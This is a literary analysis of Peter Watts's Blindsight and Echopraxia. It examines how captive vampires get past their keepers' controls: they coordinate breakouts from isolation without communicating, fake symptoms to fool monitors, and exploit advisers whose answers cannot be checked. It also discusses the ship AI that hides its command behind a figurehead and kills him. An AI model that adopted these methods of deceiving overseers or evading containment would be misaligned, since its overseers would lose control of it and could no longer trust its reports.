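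FizerPharm would be in a stronger position if it owned many vampires and gave each one only work that another could take over. In Texas it was willing to lose subjects, but they were prisoners and cost it very little. A buyer who has paid for one vampire and built a business around its advice will be more careful with it. Punishing a vampire by briefly withholding treatment would cost less than killing it, but repeated seizures could damage the brain that the buyer is paying for.

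### Frightened advisers

Even if a vampire stays put and obeys, its owner still has to know whether its answers are true. The better the owner is at catching lies, the more the fear of death discourages the vampire from lying. If the owner would catch only one lie in a thousand, the vampire may well think lying is worth the risk.

An ordinary person could spend an afternoon dividing a six-digit number by each of the 168 primes below a thousand and confirm what Donnie saw at once about whether it is prime. But the speaker wants vampires to solve political, environmental, technological and even philosophical problems that no human mind can solve, so the owners are paying for the answers they are least able to check. A technological answer may be a machine that works or doesn't, although it might also work for ten years and then do something else. A political answer may take a generation to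 test, and there is no obvious way to test a philosophical one.

Fear also leads an adviser to say what its owner wants to hear. A vampire whose next dose depends on pleasing a customer has reason to learn what that customer likes to be told. Truthful advice might satisfy the customer, if the customer can recognise that it is true.

The speaker has already given a reason not to trust what vampires say. Garlic does nothing to them, and he suggests that they may have started the garlic story themselves so that people would rely on garlic instead of building crucifixes. He admits that this account may be pure invention. But he thinks vampires could mislead their prey about how to stay safe from them, and a few minutes later he assures his audience that vampires have accepted the company's controls. He doesn't ask whether the company could tell if they were pretending.

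### Two vampires in one room

Vampires are also a danger to each other, which gives the company a second, unplanned barrier. The marketing department planned to sell teams of vampires, but gave up after putting two in the same room. The speaker shows a slide of the result and says that natural selection never taught vampires "to play nicely together".

He describes this as a commercial disappointment, but it may do more for safety than the drug does. Most ways of getting round the drug are easier with help. One vampire could steal doses while another distracted the guards, and a vampire who had worked out how to make the molecule could supply the rest. Vampires that attack each other on sight are unlikely to cooperate like this. An owner could also use the hostility to check their answers, by putting the same question to two vampires in separate cells. Each would be glad to see the other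 dead, so neither would have much reason to cover up the other's lies.

But the vampires' hostility to one another is a less reliable safeguard than it looks. The speaker has also said that vampires bred about as fast as humans do. They sometimes interbred with people, but a subspecies that only did that would soon have been absorbed into the human population, so vampires must have been able to mate with each other without one always killing the other. The hostility must therefore give way under some conditions. The company doesn't appear to have looked for them. Its only test was a marketing trial, and it stopped when that went badly.

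Mutual hatred also doesn't stop vampires who never meet from having the same idea. Two of them, asked the same question in separate cells, might both see that the same false answer would help free them, and give it without communicating. The speaker assumes that vampires would have to arrange any cooperation, and so doubts that they could ever have agreed to hibernate together. In *Echopraxia*, according to SuperSummary, captive vampires kept isolated from one another attack the staff in unison.

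### The people holding the leash

All of these safeguards need keepers who notice trouble and understand it. Donnie's behaviour had changed for days before he died, as he tried to avoid the display that was endangering him. FizerPharm's staff noticed, decided that he was being difficult and forced him to look. They misread a sick child who wasn't hiding anything, and they would be no better at reading a vampire that was doing its best to hide an escape plan.

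The speaker has learned very little from this. He calls the boy's death a tragedy in terms of the research, and says that Donnie would want the company to push on. He reassures anyone who doubts that vampires could fit into modern society that sociopaths already do well in business, and that corporations, as legal persons, meet the diagnostic criteria for sociopathy. He doesn't notice that this also describes the company that keeps the vampires. A company without a conscience might be willing to withhold a drug, which would make its threat more believable, but it would be just as willing to lengthen the doses, skip the checks or sell a vampire to someone careless if there were money in it.

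Watts had seen a milder conflict of interest first-hand. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Peter Watts* (2020), he describes the research job he quit, a little over a year at a marine mammal consortium that was supposed to find out why the North Pacific's sea lions were disappearing. Almost all the consortium's money came from the American fishing industry, which had begun taking huge quantities of fish from the same waters just before the decline. The conflict at FizerPharm is more direct, because the scientist who judges whether vampires are safe works for the company that sells them.

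By the time of the talk, the decision has more or less been made, and the first commercial batch is already gestating. The speaker expects the American drug regulator to approve it within the month. Several poorer countries have also offered to host the work with low taxes and lenient rules, so a refusal would only move the vampires somewhere with less supervision. He dismisses environmental groups who fear that vampires might wipe out humanity as "the usual alarmists", although Watts's endnotes to *Blindsight* call the company's campaign "ill-fated". He puts no limit on what humanity could gain, and says that as long as the company takes precautions, it can "virtually guarantee that nothing will go wrong".

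## Sarasti's seizure and the question of who was in command

Jukka Sarasti dies in the last hour of the *Theseus* mission, minutes after injecting the drug that should have protected him. Rorschach has already burned a hole in the base of the ship's spine, so *Theseus* would break in two if it accelerated hard enough to leave orbit. Rorschach has since dived beneath the clouds of the dark planet, and Sarasti expects it back in about an hour. He tells Siri that they can't win. He plans to use the ship's antimatter to destroy both *Theseus* and Rorschach, but he wants one witness to leave first. A drone could carry the records home, but people could refuse to believe it, so Siri gets the only berth on the shuttle *Charybdis*.

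### The last few minutes

Siri is sure that Amanda Bates is about to mutiny. Sarasti tells him that she isn't planning to and doesn't want to. He says synthesists are supposed to have no opinions, so Siri assumes that any opinion he has is somebody else's. Sarasti then injects himself in the throat and pushes Siri out into the spine, the ship's central corridor. Grunts line the walls, and the corridor is stretching to make room for a battle.

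Bates calls from the front of the ship to say that something is happening, and Sarasti brings up her feed on the bulkhead. The engines then fire without warning, turning the corridor into a vertical shaft. Sarasti catches a rung with one hand and Siri with the other, and they hang ten metres above the deck. He shouts for Bates and for Susan James, the linguist. The Captain answers over the public address system, which Siri notes is unusual. It reports that James has barricaded herself in the bridge, disabled the automatic overrides and started the burn, and that it is shutting down the reactor to stop her. Sarasti orders a channel to the bridge and then lets go.

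The engines cut out before Sarasti hits the deck, and he floats in convulsions, foaming at the mouth. Six small windows now lie over the main display in front of where he was hanging, in two rows of three, and their black borders form two large crosses. An unprotected vampire could not safely look at them from close by, and the seams of the hull plates and the edges of the grunts add more right angles on every side. Donnie Maass, the company's first patient, died in front of a similar arrangement. But Siri has just watched Sarasti take the drug that should have protected him, so he concludes that someone "had spiked Sarasti's drugs".

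Bates doesn't answer, the grunts hold their positions, and the Captain only recites damage reports. Siri pushes Sarasti towards the infirmary and finds that someone has closed a hatch in the past few minutes. As he reaches for it, a grunt drives a spike into Sarasti's skull and begins chewing at the back of his neck. The lights go out. When Bates comes through the hatch wearing a headlamp, that grunt is drifting dead in the air, and she says she made it destroy itself.

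Armed scramblers are already on the hull when Sarasti's corpse grips Siri's shoulder. The Captain is controlling the body through an optical port in the neck. The spike has ruined the brain's speech areas, so the body grunts, clicks and types with one hand on a handpad. It takes Siri to the shuttle, straps him in and shuts the lid. Bates stays behind to hold the corridor.

### What was in the injector

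Siri infers the tampering in a few seconds beside Sarasti's convulsing body, and nobody ever examines the injector. Sarasti had recently changed the way he took the drug, which a pump implanted in his head used to deliver. When *Theseus* moved to within nine kilometres of Rorschach, he switched the pump off, because the alien's magnetic fields might burn out any electronics inside a skull, and began injecting by hand. The sealed pump would have been very hard to tamper with, but the injector hung in a sheath stuck to a strut in his quarters.

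If the body clears half of the drug every six hours, ten minutes removes only about two per cent of it. Replacing a dose with water would have made Sarasti convulse so soon only if he had let the previous dose run down to within two per cent of the minimum he needed. So if somebody tampered with the drug, they either added something to block it or trigger a seizure directly, or had been weakening his doses for days.

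The timing of the seizure is less of a coincidence than it looks. Everyone aboard knew roughly when Rorschach would return, and a careful vampire would take another dose of his medication before a battle. Anyone who tampered with that dose could expect him to take it at about the worst possible moment.

Sarasti may also have had the seizure without any sabotage. He might have injected his dose too late for it to take effect, after a long talk with Siri. Or Rorschach might have triggered the seizure from outside. Its fields had caused blindness and hallucinations in people who went aboard, and it was building up an enormous electrical charge at the time. Siri, who had severe epilepsy as a child, was hanging from Sarasti's other hand and felt nothing, but that doesn't rule Rorschach out, because a vampire's visual cortex is much easier to push into a seizure.

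### James, and whoever was inside her

The strongest suspect is James, or something using her body. Sarasti had sent her back to her hibernation pod for the battle and posted Bates on the bridge, yet minutes later James has the bridge and Bates is somewhere else. Siri never finds out how they changed places. The voice on the open channel shouts that they are getting out of there, and he can't match it to any of James's four known personalities. The burn also sends the ship the wrong way, towards Rorschach. Siri doesn't believe James could make such a mistake, because everyone aboard had trained to fly the ship by hand.

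Bates thinks a fifth personality has formed in James's head and is panicking. Years later, alone in the shuttle, Siri decides that Rorschach planted it during James's visits and left it to grow until it was useful. His one piece of earlier evidence comes from weeks before, when Sarasti summoned Robert Cunningham, the biologist, and somebody opened James's medical file. The file showed raised oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust. At the time Siri put the odds at 82 per cent that Sarasti found James too trusting, but he now takes the hormone as the only visible trace of the new personality. Sarasti had evidently worried about her too, because on a later raid he had Cunningham sedate three of her personalities and sent in only the one he thought most resistant to Rorschach's influence.

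TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, treats the origin and aims of the fifth personality as unresolved, and points out that panic does not explain why the drug failed. This gap is the main weakness in Bates's account. A frightened new mind might seize the controls on impulse, but doctoring an injector takes planning and access to Sarasti's quarters. The voice's plea for somebody to restart the reactor doesn't sound like a careful poisoner either. If James's hands did tamper with the drug, Rorschach's plan is a better explanation than the personality's fear.

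### Bates

Siri first accuses Bates, and he has reasons. She had argued against provoking Rorschach. Earlier in the mission Sarasti had attacked and wounded Siri, apparently to shock him out of his detachment, and Bates told Sarasti afterwards that he would be in the brig if the ship had one. One of her machines killed Sarasti. She was also at the front of the ship just before James took the bridge.

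Her conduct counts in her favour. She destroys the grunt that killed Sarasti, orders Siri to leave with the corpse and stays to fight scramblers that will certainly kill her. A mutineer who wanted to save herself would have taken the berth. Siri's belief that she was plotting is also poor evidence, because it rests on his reading of her posture and expression, and Sarasti had just told him that he was reading himself. (Sarasti was hardly a neutral witness on whether his crew wanted him gone, but he did invite Siri to ask her.)

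When Siri says that she killed Sarasti, she denies it, but he never asks about the drug. Her answer covers only the spike, although the TV Tropes editors take it as clearing her of the sabotage too. She might in principle have doctored the injector and then been horrified by what followed, but nothing she does suggests it.

### The Captain

The Captain does not dispute killing Sarasti. When Siri asks why it did, the corpse types "SEIZNG. CLDNT CNTRL." The message has no subject, so it could mean that Sarasti had lost control of himself or that the Captain had lost control of Sarasti. Either way, the killing was useful, because nobody could control Sarasti's body while it convulsed. Destroying much of his brain stopped the convulsions and let the Captain drive his muscles through the brainstem, which carries signals from the brain to the rest of the body. Treatment in the infirmary, on the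 other side of the hatch, might have saved him, but the scramblers reached the hull within minutes.

Either the Captain or Sarasti had already taken control of one of Bates's grunts during Sarasti's attack on Siri. The grunt hovered at Sarasti's shoulder and aimed at Siri. Bates checked her machines afterwards and told Sarasti she was satisfied that he no longer had access to them, but someone evidently still did.

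The Captain killed Sarasti, but that doesn't prove it poisoned him. It had the means, since it ran the ship that stored or made his supplies, and it may have put the six windows on the display. But it had nothing to gain. Sarasti could still talk and was already dragging Siri to the shuttle, which is all the Captain used his body for afterwards. By killing him, the Captain lost an excellent interpreter and was left with a body that could communicate only by typing a few words without vowels. The Captain also stopped the burn, which saved Sarasti from a fall that would have broken both his legs.

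### Rorschach, acting through others

Rorschach gained most from the confusion. Within a few minutes its enemy's commander was down, the main engine was off for at least 27 minutes and the ship was falling towards it. Rorschach had used one of the crew's own machines before. A grunt that Bates was controlling by hand once killed a scrambler without her order, and she called it a random fault. Cunningham replied that a random fault would not aim so well at a moving target. The captured scramblers later used the dead scrambler as a decoy in their escape.

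Cunningham also gave the best account of how Rorschach could use people. He told Bates that with a magnet to her head he could make her kick Siri and swear afterwards that she had meant to. He said Rorschach could do far more, including making the crew hand over the ship's secrets and then forget they had done it. If he was right, whoever tampered with the injector may not have known it, and anyone who had been inside Rorschach is a suspect, including Siri, who sat in Sarasti's quarters just before the dose.

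This explanation fits everything, but that is a weakness, because no denial or alibi could count against it. The direction of the burn is also weaker evidence than it seems. Rorschach wanted *Theseus* close, but so did the Captain, which had to bring the antimatter within range. Siri later assumes that the ship's final approach was deliberate. When Siri lists the moves Rorschach had prepared long in advance, he names the rogue grunt and the planted personality but doesn't mention the drug.

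Rorschach acting through James is the most likely of the four. This explains the doctored dose, the burn and the attack together, and doesn't require an ally with a reason to help. Cunningham is another possibility. He did the ship's medical work and had begged to leave, and although a scrambler carried him off before the battle, he could have weakened the drug supply earlier. Watts leaves the question open in *Blindsight*, and Siri, the only survivor, stops asking it.

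### Was it ever him?

At the shuttle, Siri asks the corpse whether Sarasti ever spoke for himself or decided anything, or whether the crew had been following the Captain all along. The Captain first tells him to go. When he presses, it types, "U DISLKE ORDRS FRM MCHNES. HAPPIER THS WAY."

The simplest reading is that Sarasti had been a puppet from the start. The Captain spoke to the crew through him, and a cable connected him to the ship at the brainstem, where someone would plug in to steer a body, instead of at the cortex, where thinking happens. Siri gives an innocent reason, that all the nerve traffic meets at the brainstem and a cable there can carry the most information, but he still finds it disquieting. The reply also fits a habit he later thinks he sees in the ship. He suspects that when it heard the captive scramblers tapping to each other, it turned up the sound on James's feed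 so that she would think the discovery was hers.

The equipment is evidence against this reading, at least if it means that the Captain was moving Sarasti from moment to moment. In his last days Sarasti walked about without the cable, and there should have been no radio link either, because he had ordered everyone's implants and wireless devices off before the ship came close to Rorschach. Yet he talked, fought and argued about consciousness. To run the body after his death, the Captain needed a grunt to fit a new optical port in its neck. The Captain would hardly have needed the port if it could already steer him without a cable.

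His behaviour during the burn also fits poorly with the idea that the ship was controlling him. He shouts an order to the ship to open a channel just after it has spoken over the loudspeakers. If the ship were controlling him, it wouldn't need him to give it orders, unless it was acting for Siri's benefit, and it had more urgent problems at that moment.

A weaker version of the puppet reading survives these objections. The Captain might have made every important decision while Sarasti was plugged in, then sent him out to announce it. Sarasti asks Siri to forgive him for leaving Siri the whole burden of persuasion, then says, "I don't know what I'm doing." He might well say that if the Captain had given him conclusions without reasons. The line may equally express honest doubt, or be Watts's play on Christ's words at the crucifixion, since Siri later says that Sarasti died for our sins.

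The opposite reading is that Sarasti commanded until he died, and then the Captain took over. This explains the new port, the ruined speech and the clumsy typing, and it takes the first typed message at face value, as a remark about an emergency. It doesn't explain the second message, because Siri had asked about the whole mission and "happier this way" describes a lasting arrangement. The Captain was also unlikely to be a mere tool, since it had its own voice, could take over grunts and had the judgement to kill its commander and finish his errand.

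In the shuttle, Siri concludes that Sarasti and the Captain worked as partners. He writes of "whatever hybridized intelligence those two formed" and calls them the real players, with the rest of the crew as pawns. The best evidence for this comes an hour before the end, when he finds Sarasti in his quarters surrounded by dozens of screaming faces. Sarasti explains that they are statistics on Rorschach's growth. Each of 113 facial measurements stands for a variable, because the brain devotes so much of its capacity to reading faces, and the software uses expressions of agony to suit a hunter. If the Captain had done all the thinking, it would have had no reason to display the data in a form that only a vampire could use, so Sarasti was evidently looking for something in it.

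The Captain was also running below full strength. Bates tells Siri that Sarasti had taken its quantum processors offline before the ship reached orbit, because the radiation would have disrupted them. Sarasti therefore had something to contribute, and he could apparently limit the Captain even though it also limited him.

Even if Sarasti and the Captain were partners, one of them could have been in charge. The novel has no scene in which they openly disagree, so nobody watching could tell whether Sarasti was deciding, advising or obeying. The only clear test came when he could no longer function and the Captain killed him without consulting anyone. The Captain could manage without him, though less well. Sarasti's lack of a replacement may show how much he mattered or, if the Captain was in command, that the ship already had someone to take over.

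Sarasti had argued to Siri that no conscious self decides anything, because the brain starts to act before the self knows about it, and the self then takes the credit. On that view, Siri doesn't decide things either. We can still ask whether the work that led to a decision happened in Sarasti's brain or in the ship's computers, and the faces suggest that at least some of it happened in his brain.

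The Captain's reply also deserves some suspicion. The Captain was trying to get a frightened man into a shuttle, and it had just told him that it was willing to arrange appearances for the crew's comfort. It explains why the orders came from Sarasti but never says that he was a puppet. Siri adds later that the crew didn't much like taking orders from a vampire either, but their dislike may have suited the Captain, because Bates and Siri directed their resentment at Sarasti. If Bates had mutinied and removed him, she would have taken command from the visible officer, and the Captain would still have been running the ship.

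### A leash with nobody holding it

FizerPharm's argument for keeping vampires assumed that the company would decide whether a vampire got its drug. Aboard *Theseus* nobody has the job of withholding the drug, so it can't be used to make Sarasti obey, but anyone who can reach his injector can still use it to bring him down. The glitch works the same way whether that person is a worried keeper, a saboteur, or a linguist being used by an alien.

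Openly withholding a drug gives the vampire a chance to obey. Sarasti can't save himself by obeying when his dose has been secretly altered, because no one has demanded anything of him and he doesn't know that anything is wrong until he convulses. A safeguard meant to influence his choices therefore worked only as a way to kill him.

The arrangement also failed when Sarasti was most needed, which was partly predictable. Taking the ship so close to Rorschach made him switch from the protected pump to the exposed injector. The battle filled the corridor with grunts, whose edges are full of right angles, and covered the walls with tactical windows. It also left him less time to notice an early symptom and fewer people free to help him. Each of these made a seizure more likely just as it became more dangerous, so a good safety record in quiet weeks would have been weak evidence of how the arrangement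 would hold up in a fight.

Some of this could have been prevented. Sarasti could have kept two sealed supplies from separate batches, or tested each new dose by glancing at a cross just too small to hurt him, since Donnie seems to have felt uneasy about the display for days before it killed him. A second commander in the spare pods would also have helped. But if a supply is secure enough to stop a saboteur, a keeper can't withhold it either. To control Sarasti by withholding the drug, the company had to leave it within someone's reach, and it couldn't choose who would have access aboard *Theseus*.

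## The vampires' escape in Echopraxia

*Echopraxia* opens at a research facility whose captive vampires all attack the staff at the same moment. According to SuperSummary, the keepers had isolated them from one another, so they had no obvious way to agree on a plan. One of them, Valerie, corners research associate Sachita Bhar in an observation room with no crosses. She tells Bhar to imagine Christ on the cross, and Bhar dies in the seizures that follow.

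Watts never shows what Valerie is thinking. In the comments under *Jewels and Cataracts* (2014), a blog post about what he thought had gone wrong with the novel, he says he meant to write some sections from her point of view. Vampires follow several trains of thought at once, so he planned to print each one in its own column, but he decided this would be too confusing. Readers have to work out her aims from what she does, mostly as seen by the biologist Daniel Brüks, who is terrified of her.

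The facility had at least five ways of controlling its vampires, and none of them prevented the breakout.

| Safeguard | Purpose | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Crucifix glitch | To make buildings deadly to an untreated vampire | Valerie became immune |
| Control of antiEuclideans | To make vampires depend on their keepers | Valerie no longer needed the drug, and the others could act before theirs wore off |
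| Isolation | To stop vampires planning together | Each could reach the same plan alone |
| Mutual hostility | To stop vampires cooperating | They could attack without meeting |
| Observation by staff | To catch trouble early | It gave Valerie time with the people she wanted to harm |

### Attacking together without meeting

FizerPharm's speaker doubted that vampires could ever have agreed to hibernate together, but the captives in *Echopraxia* coordinate an escape, which is just as hard. SuperSummary doesn't explain how they do it. Most likely, each vampire worked out alone what the others would conclude and trusted them to act on it.

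People can do this in a small way. The economist Thomas Schelling asked an informal sample of people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better for meeting than eleven o'clock, but each person expected the other to choose it.

Suppose the facility holds six vampires, and each must pick an hour of the day to attack. If they pick at random, the chance that all six choose the same hour is one in 24⁵, or about one in eight million. If they reason about it, they will look for an hour that stands out, perhaps the one when the night shift is tired and the day shift hasn't arrived. Strange Horizons says that vampires can anticipate what others will do "to an unparalleled degree", and here each is predicting minds that work like its own. A vampire that finds the best hour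 can be fairly sure that the other five have found it too.

The keepers probably made it easier for the vampires to coordinate their escape. A good laboratory treats its subjects alike so that researchers can interpret any differences between them. Vampires who got the same meals, the same lighting and the same dose at the same time of day therefore had the same clues. Isolation stopped them from passing messages, but they hardly needed to if each could already guess what the others would say.

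They didn't have to be certain of each other either. An escape is worth trying when its chance of success is greater than S/F, the value of life in captivity divided by the value of life in freedom. Suppose a vampire acting alone has a 5% chance of getting out, and six acting together have a 70% chance. If one of them believes with probability q that the other five will all move, it should attack when

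0.7q + 0.05(1 − q) > S/F.

If captivity is worth 30% as much as freedom, q has to be more than about 38%. If the other five decide independently, each of them must then be about 83% likely to act. If captivity is worth only 10% as much as freedom, 60% each is enough. Valerie's keepers spent their time testing how close they could bring her to a fatal seizure, so she can't have valued captivity highly, and she could guess that the others felt the same. Six similar minds with the same evidence will also tend to make the same choice, so all six are more likely to act than if they decided independently.

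The company had counted on both isolation and the vampires' hostility toward each other to contain them, but isolation also stopped that hostility from protecting anyone. Two vampires in one room would have attacked each other. Because the keepers had made sure that no two shared a room, each could kill the staff around its own cell and leave by its own route.

The vampires may have had a simpler way to communicate. According to TV Tropes, their clicking comes from an ancestral language apparently related to Hadza, a Tanzanian language that uses clicks. Clicks might travel along a pipe or an air duct. The staff might also have unknowingly carried signals from cell to cell, if one vampire could train a researcher to tap a pen in a certain rhythm and another could interpret it.

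Anyone trying to prevent a second breakout would need to know whether the vampires had used a hidden signal or had each reached the same conclusion independently. Soundproofing and separate staff would block a signal. To stop vampires reaching the same conclusion independently, the keepers would have to give each one different evidence, with meals, lights and doses at different and irregular hours. Even this might fail, because a vampire could work out from these precautions that there were others nearby and that the keepers were afraid of them acting together.

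### The death of Sachita Bhar

Seliger (2015), in *Echopraxia — Peter Watts*, quotes a few lines from just before Bhar's death. Valerie stands over her "like an insectile statue", and part of Bhar's mind still notes Valerie's proportions, including the long limbs that shed the heat of a fast metabolism. Bhar is still treating Valerie as a specimen, though Valerie had evidently been studying her too.

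Valerie habitually clicks her teeth and taps on whatever is near her. According to TV Tropes, this is part of a method for making people have seizures on command. SuperSummary describes her later using it on a spaceship's crew, with rhythmic taps that change how their brains respond and painted symbols that frighten anyone who glimpses them. Through many exposures that seem meaningless, she sensitizes a person to a cue until the cue alone is enough to trigger the response.

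Bhar must have experienced most of this on ordinary working days before the breakout. A researcher would expect a caged predator to fidget, and might even have noted the tapping. FizerPharm's staff had misread Donnie Maass in much the same way, but he was only trying to protect himself, while Valerie was preparing an attack.

Repeated weak stimulation can make an ordinary brain prone to seizures. In the 1960s the psychologist Graham Goddard gave rats a mild electrical pulse to the brain every day. At first it did very little, but after a week or two the same pulse caused convulsions. Neuroscientists call this kindling. Goddard stimulated the brain directly with electrodes, which is very different from tapping on a table. Ideas can set off seizures too, although only in people who are already susceptible. Some people with epilepsy have seizures when they hear certain music, and a few have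 had one just from thinking about the music.

Valerie probably trained Bhar's brain to respond to a single idea rather than giving Bhar the vampires' own glitch. An untreated vampire can't walk through an ordinary building with its eyes open, and Bhar had presumably come through several doorways to get to work. Valerie could, however, have finished the process in the observation room, where the lack of crosses would have kept Bhar alive long enough to hear the instruction. An imagined cross also doesn't fit the thirty-degree rule very well. In some of the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn's experiments, people could enlarge an imagined object to only about twenty degrees before its edges seemed to spill out of view.

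She chose that idea well, because almost anyone can picture a crucifixion at once, and it's very hard not to picture something that somebody has just named. She may also have wanted Bhar to know what the staff had been doing to her.

In one respect Bhar was worse off than any vampire. A vampire can protect itself by shutting its eyes, tilting its head, keeping its distance or taking a drug, but Bhar couldn't look away from something she was imagining, and she didn't know there was anything to avoid. According to TV Tropes, anyone who knows the trick can use it on a person who has been through the preparation, so Valerie didn't have to set off the seizure herself.

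### How the experiments made Valerie immune

According to TV Tropes, the facility's staff ran numerous experiments on Valerie to find out how much of a right angle she could see without dying, and the experiments eventually made her immune to the glitch.

This resembles a treatment that the neurologist Francis Forster used for people whose seizures had specific triggers. He repeatedly exposed them to a harmlessly weak version of the trigger and gradually made it stronger, after which some of them could tolerate it at full strength. An experimenter looking for the largest cross a vampire can safely see has to do nearly the same thing, starting with a small cross, enlarging it in steps and stopping before it does harm.

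In the simple model of the glitch, each set of cells drives the other with strength g, and activity runs away once g reaches 1. If a large cross gives Valerie a g of 1.2 and each session lowers it by three per cent, g is just under 1 after six sessions. The cross still causes an enormous surge, but it eventually settles. After 29 sessions g is below 0.5, and the cross does no more than double the activity. The three per cent is only illustrative, but a research programme could easily run to that many sessions.

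She would have had good reason to keep convulsing when the staff expected it. They were measuring her seizures from the outside, and since she could induce seizures in other people, she could probably fake them too.

The glitch and the drug therefore failed together, because only a vampire who has seizures needs a drug against them. Keepers were wrong to list them as separate safeguards. The novel's other captives may not have been immune, but they didn't need to be, because their last doses would have kept working for hours, long enough to get away and steal a supply.

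### The attack on the monastery

According to TV Tropes, Valerie acquired a small private army of military zombies, soldiers whose conscious minds have been switched off, as she escaped. In the novel's published opening chapters, a zombie's hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories, is inactive, as are the planning areas at the front of the brain. Extra wiring runs straight from the midbrain to the areas that control movement. Parts of the brain are perhaps a tenth of a degree cooler than normal, too small a difference for Brüks's field sensors to register. Up close, a zombie can be recognized by its eyes, which show no awareness.

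Zombies are useful allies for a vampire who can't work with her own kind. They don't hesitate, plot or provoke her territorial rage. They are also fast. Brüks, watching from the Oregon desert, works out that one is running at almost nine metres a second, about the pace of a top 400-metre runner, and it keeps this up for kilometres.

Brüks notices the zombies because his wildlife traps start to fail, one after another, in a line leading to his tent. He flees on a motorbike towards the monastery of the Bicameral monks. On the way he sees more zombies closing in from the other side and realises that he is not the target. The attackers have hacked the surveillance satellites to hide their body heat, but his cheap old sensors still picked it up, and the zombie could easily have avoided his traps and killed him in his sleep. From this Brüks decides that he has wandered into someone else's fight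 and that nobody knew he was there. A moment later a message in his goggles tells him that he is in danger and that the door is open.

His conclusion doesn't fit the evidence very well. Somebody who could hide an army from satellites could also have hidden it from a biologist. If Valerie let him see it on purpose, she was using an old hunting method, in which beaters frighten an animal towards the place where the hunter wants it. The monks are also suspects, since they admit to watching the neighbourhood and were ready for him when he came. Watts doesn't say who was responsible. According to SuperSummary, Brüks suspects at the end of the voyage that others may have arranged his decisions all along.

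The monks defend themselves by steering their power station, an artificial tornado, onto the attackers. Valerie then makes a truce with the monks, because both sides want to know what became of the starship *Theseus* and the alien probes. Government forces surround the monastery and release a biological weapon designed for the monks' altered brains, which kills 44 of them. The survivors leave for space aboard the *Crown of Thorns* and take Valerie with them.

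Within a few hours, Valerie went from attacking the monks to working with them. Since she agreed to a truce, she evidently wanted something they had, perhaps the ship or what they knew about *Theseus*, rather than their deaths. She was willing to get it by force or by agreement.

### Aboard the Crown of Thorns

On the ship, Valerie moves freely, and the others are confined with her in a much smaller space than a research facility. Wolfe (2014), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Peter Watts*, calls her "about the most compelling creation in the novel" and compares her to the creature in *Alien*. She hacks the sensors that track everyone's location, so the others can't tell when she is nearby. She also paints her symbols on the walls and taps as she moves around. Brüks eventually realises that she is installing triggers in the crew's brains, and that she frightens them because fear speeds up the process.

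That discovery changes the meaning of the scene with Valerie's broken arm, which Brüks took for the start of a hunt. In the comments under *Worst Date Ever*, readers who didn't know how the book ended came closer to the truth. One thought she was teaching him under stress, and another said the scene reminded him of training a dog. Valerie gives Brüks a task, frightens him, corrects him and has him repeat it, which would suit somebody who needs a frightened brain and many repetitions. Brüks also has a broken ankle at this point. When a reader asked whether Valerie had done that too, Watts replied that it was Rakshi Sengupta, the ship's pilot, but that the reader was "closer than you might think".

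Sengupta calls Brüks "roach" because unmodified humans are hard to kill. According to TV Tropes, he has no implants for an enemy to hack and no cancerous brain tissue for a tailored disease to attack. Lacking these doesn't protect him from Valerie, since she needs only a brain that can learn.

Later, Sengupta uses Valerie's method. She has been hunting the man whose research somebody turned into the weapon that struck down her wife, and a filter in her brain has kept her from recognising that he is Brüks. When the filter fails, she tries to set off a seizure in him, and Colonel Jim Moore shoots her. Valerie had meant the triggers for her own use, but she couldn't stop others from using them. FizerPharm had the same problem with Sarasti, whose injector could kill him no matter who tampered with it.

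Moore, a soldier, may have some protection when he fights Valerie at Icarus, the power station near the Sun, because he uses a switch that turns off his conscious mind in combat. In that state he can't easily be told to imagine anything. The novel doesn't give this as the reason he survives, and any protection is temporary, because Valerie paralyses him when they meet again on Earth.

### Playing dead at Icarus

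An alien organism has spread over the inside of Icarus like a skin. Brüks names it Portia, after a jumping spider that solves surprisingly hard problems with a tiny brain. Portia does this by simulating a larger brain one piece at a time, saving each result and feeding it into the next piece. Even a small scrap of it can think as well as a person if it has enough time.

Portia attacks the visitors, and in the confusion Valerie's zombies kill several of the monks. Moore sends the station into the Sun, destroying a fifth of Earth's energy supply. Only Moore, Sengupta and Brüks seem to have escaped. They believe Valerie burned when the ship passed briefly through direct sunlight, because they saw her spacesuit. The body inside it was that of Lianna Lutterodt, the monks' interpreter. Valerie had swapped suits with her, and a drone later finds Valerie hibernating on the outside of the hull.

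Valerie only has to hibernate until the crew stop looking for her, whereas her ancestors slept for decades so that people would forget about them. The crew knew that vampires could hibernate, but they took a familiar spacesuit as proof of who was wearing it. Even after they discover their mistake, she hides in the shuttle that takes Moore and Brüks down to Earth. On a platform in the Pacific she paralyses Moore, whose mind has been failing, and takes Brüks back to Oregon by submarine.

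### What she was working towards

Brüks ends up alone in the ruins of the monastery, where Valerie occasionally visits him. His mind grows sharper, and he eventually discovers that Portia is inside him and gradually replacing him. His body survives him and carries a genetic patch. According to SuperSummary, the patch could cure whatever stops vampires from tolerating one another. TV Tropes describes it more broadly as meant to disable the vampires' glitches. A review on The Motte, a discussion forum, also interprets Valerie's goal as ending the vampires' mutual hostility.

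Accounts agree that Brüks is the carrier but disagree about who infected him. SuperSummary says that Valerie did it with a biopsy needle while pretending to treat him. TV Tropes says in one place that she injected him with Portia while treating him for cancer, and in another that the monks infected him and she altered the infection for her own purposes. The reviewer on The Motte blames the monks.

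Valerie may have intended from the start to use whatever was on Icarus, or she may have gone for information and seen an opportunity when she found Portia. Watts says in *Jewels and Cataracts* that he wanted readers to know what was happening by the time Brüks returned to the desert, but to wonder what it meant, with Valerie's actions fitting either of two explanations. He admits that many readers never got that far. Kirkus Reviews remarked that it can be hard to tell the vampire's plans from simple catastrophe.

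The company may have created the hostility. FizerPharm's speaker attributed it to natural selection, but the reviewer on The Motte thinks the novel implies that vampires once cooperated better and that people put the intolerance into their heads. This would explain how a species whose members attacked each other on sight ever managed to breed. It would also mean that the speaker's slide of two vampires in one room showed a safety feature the company had added, whether or not he knew it, and that the patch would remove that feature.

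By the end of *Echopraxia*, Valerie has overcome the glitch and no longer needs the drug, but the novel doesn't establish that either is true of any other vampire. The vampires are still hostile to one another because the patch has only just begun to spread. Valerie carries out her whole plan without working beside another vampire, relying instead on zombies, monks and a frightened biologist.

### Her death

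Brüks kills Valerie with a biopsy needle after the two have become almost friendly. TV Tropes reports that in their last conversation she asks whether it wouldn't be nice if everyone could get along, and interprets the question as meant for Portia, which answers by making Brüks stab her. SuperSummary attributes the attack to Brüks himself, who has just worked out what she did to him.

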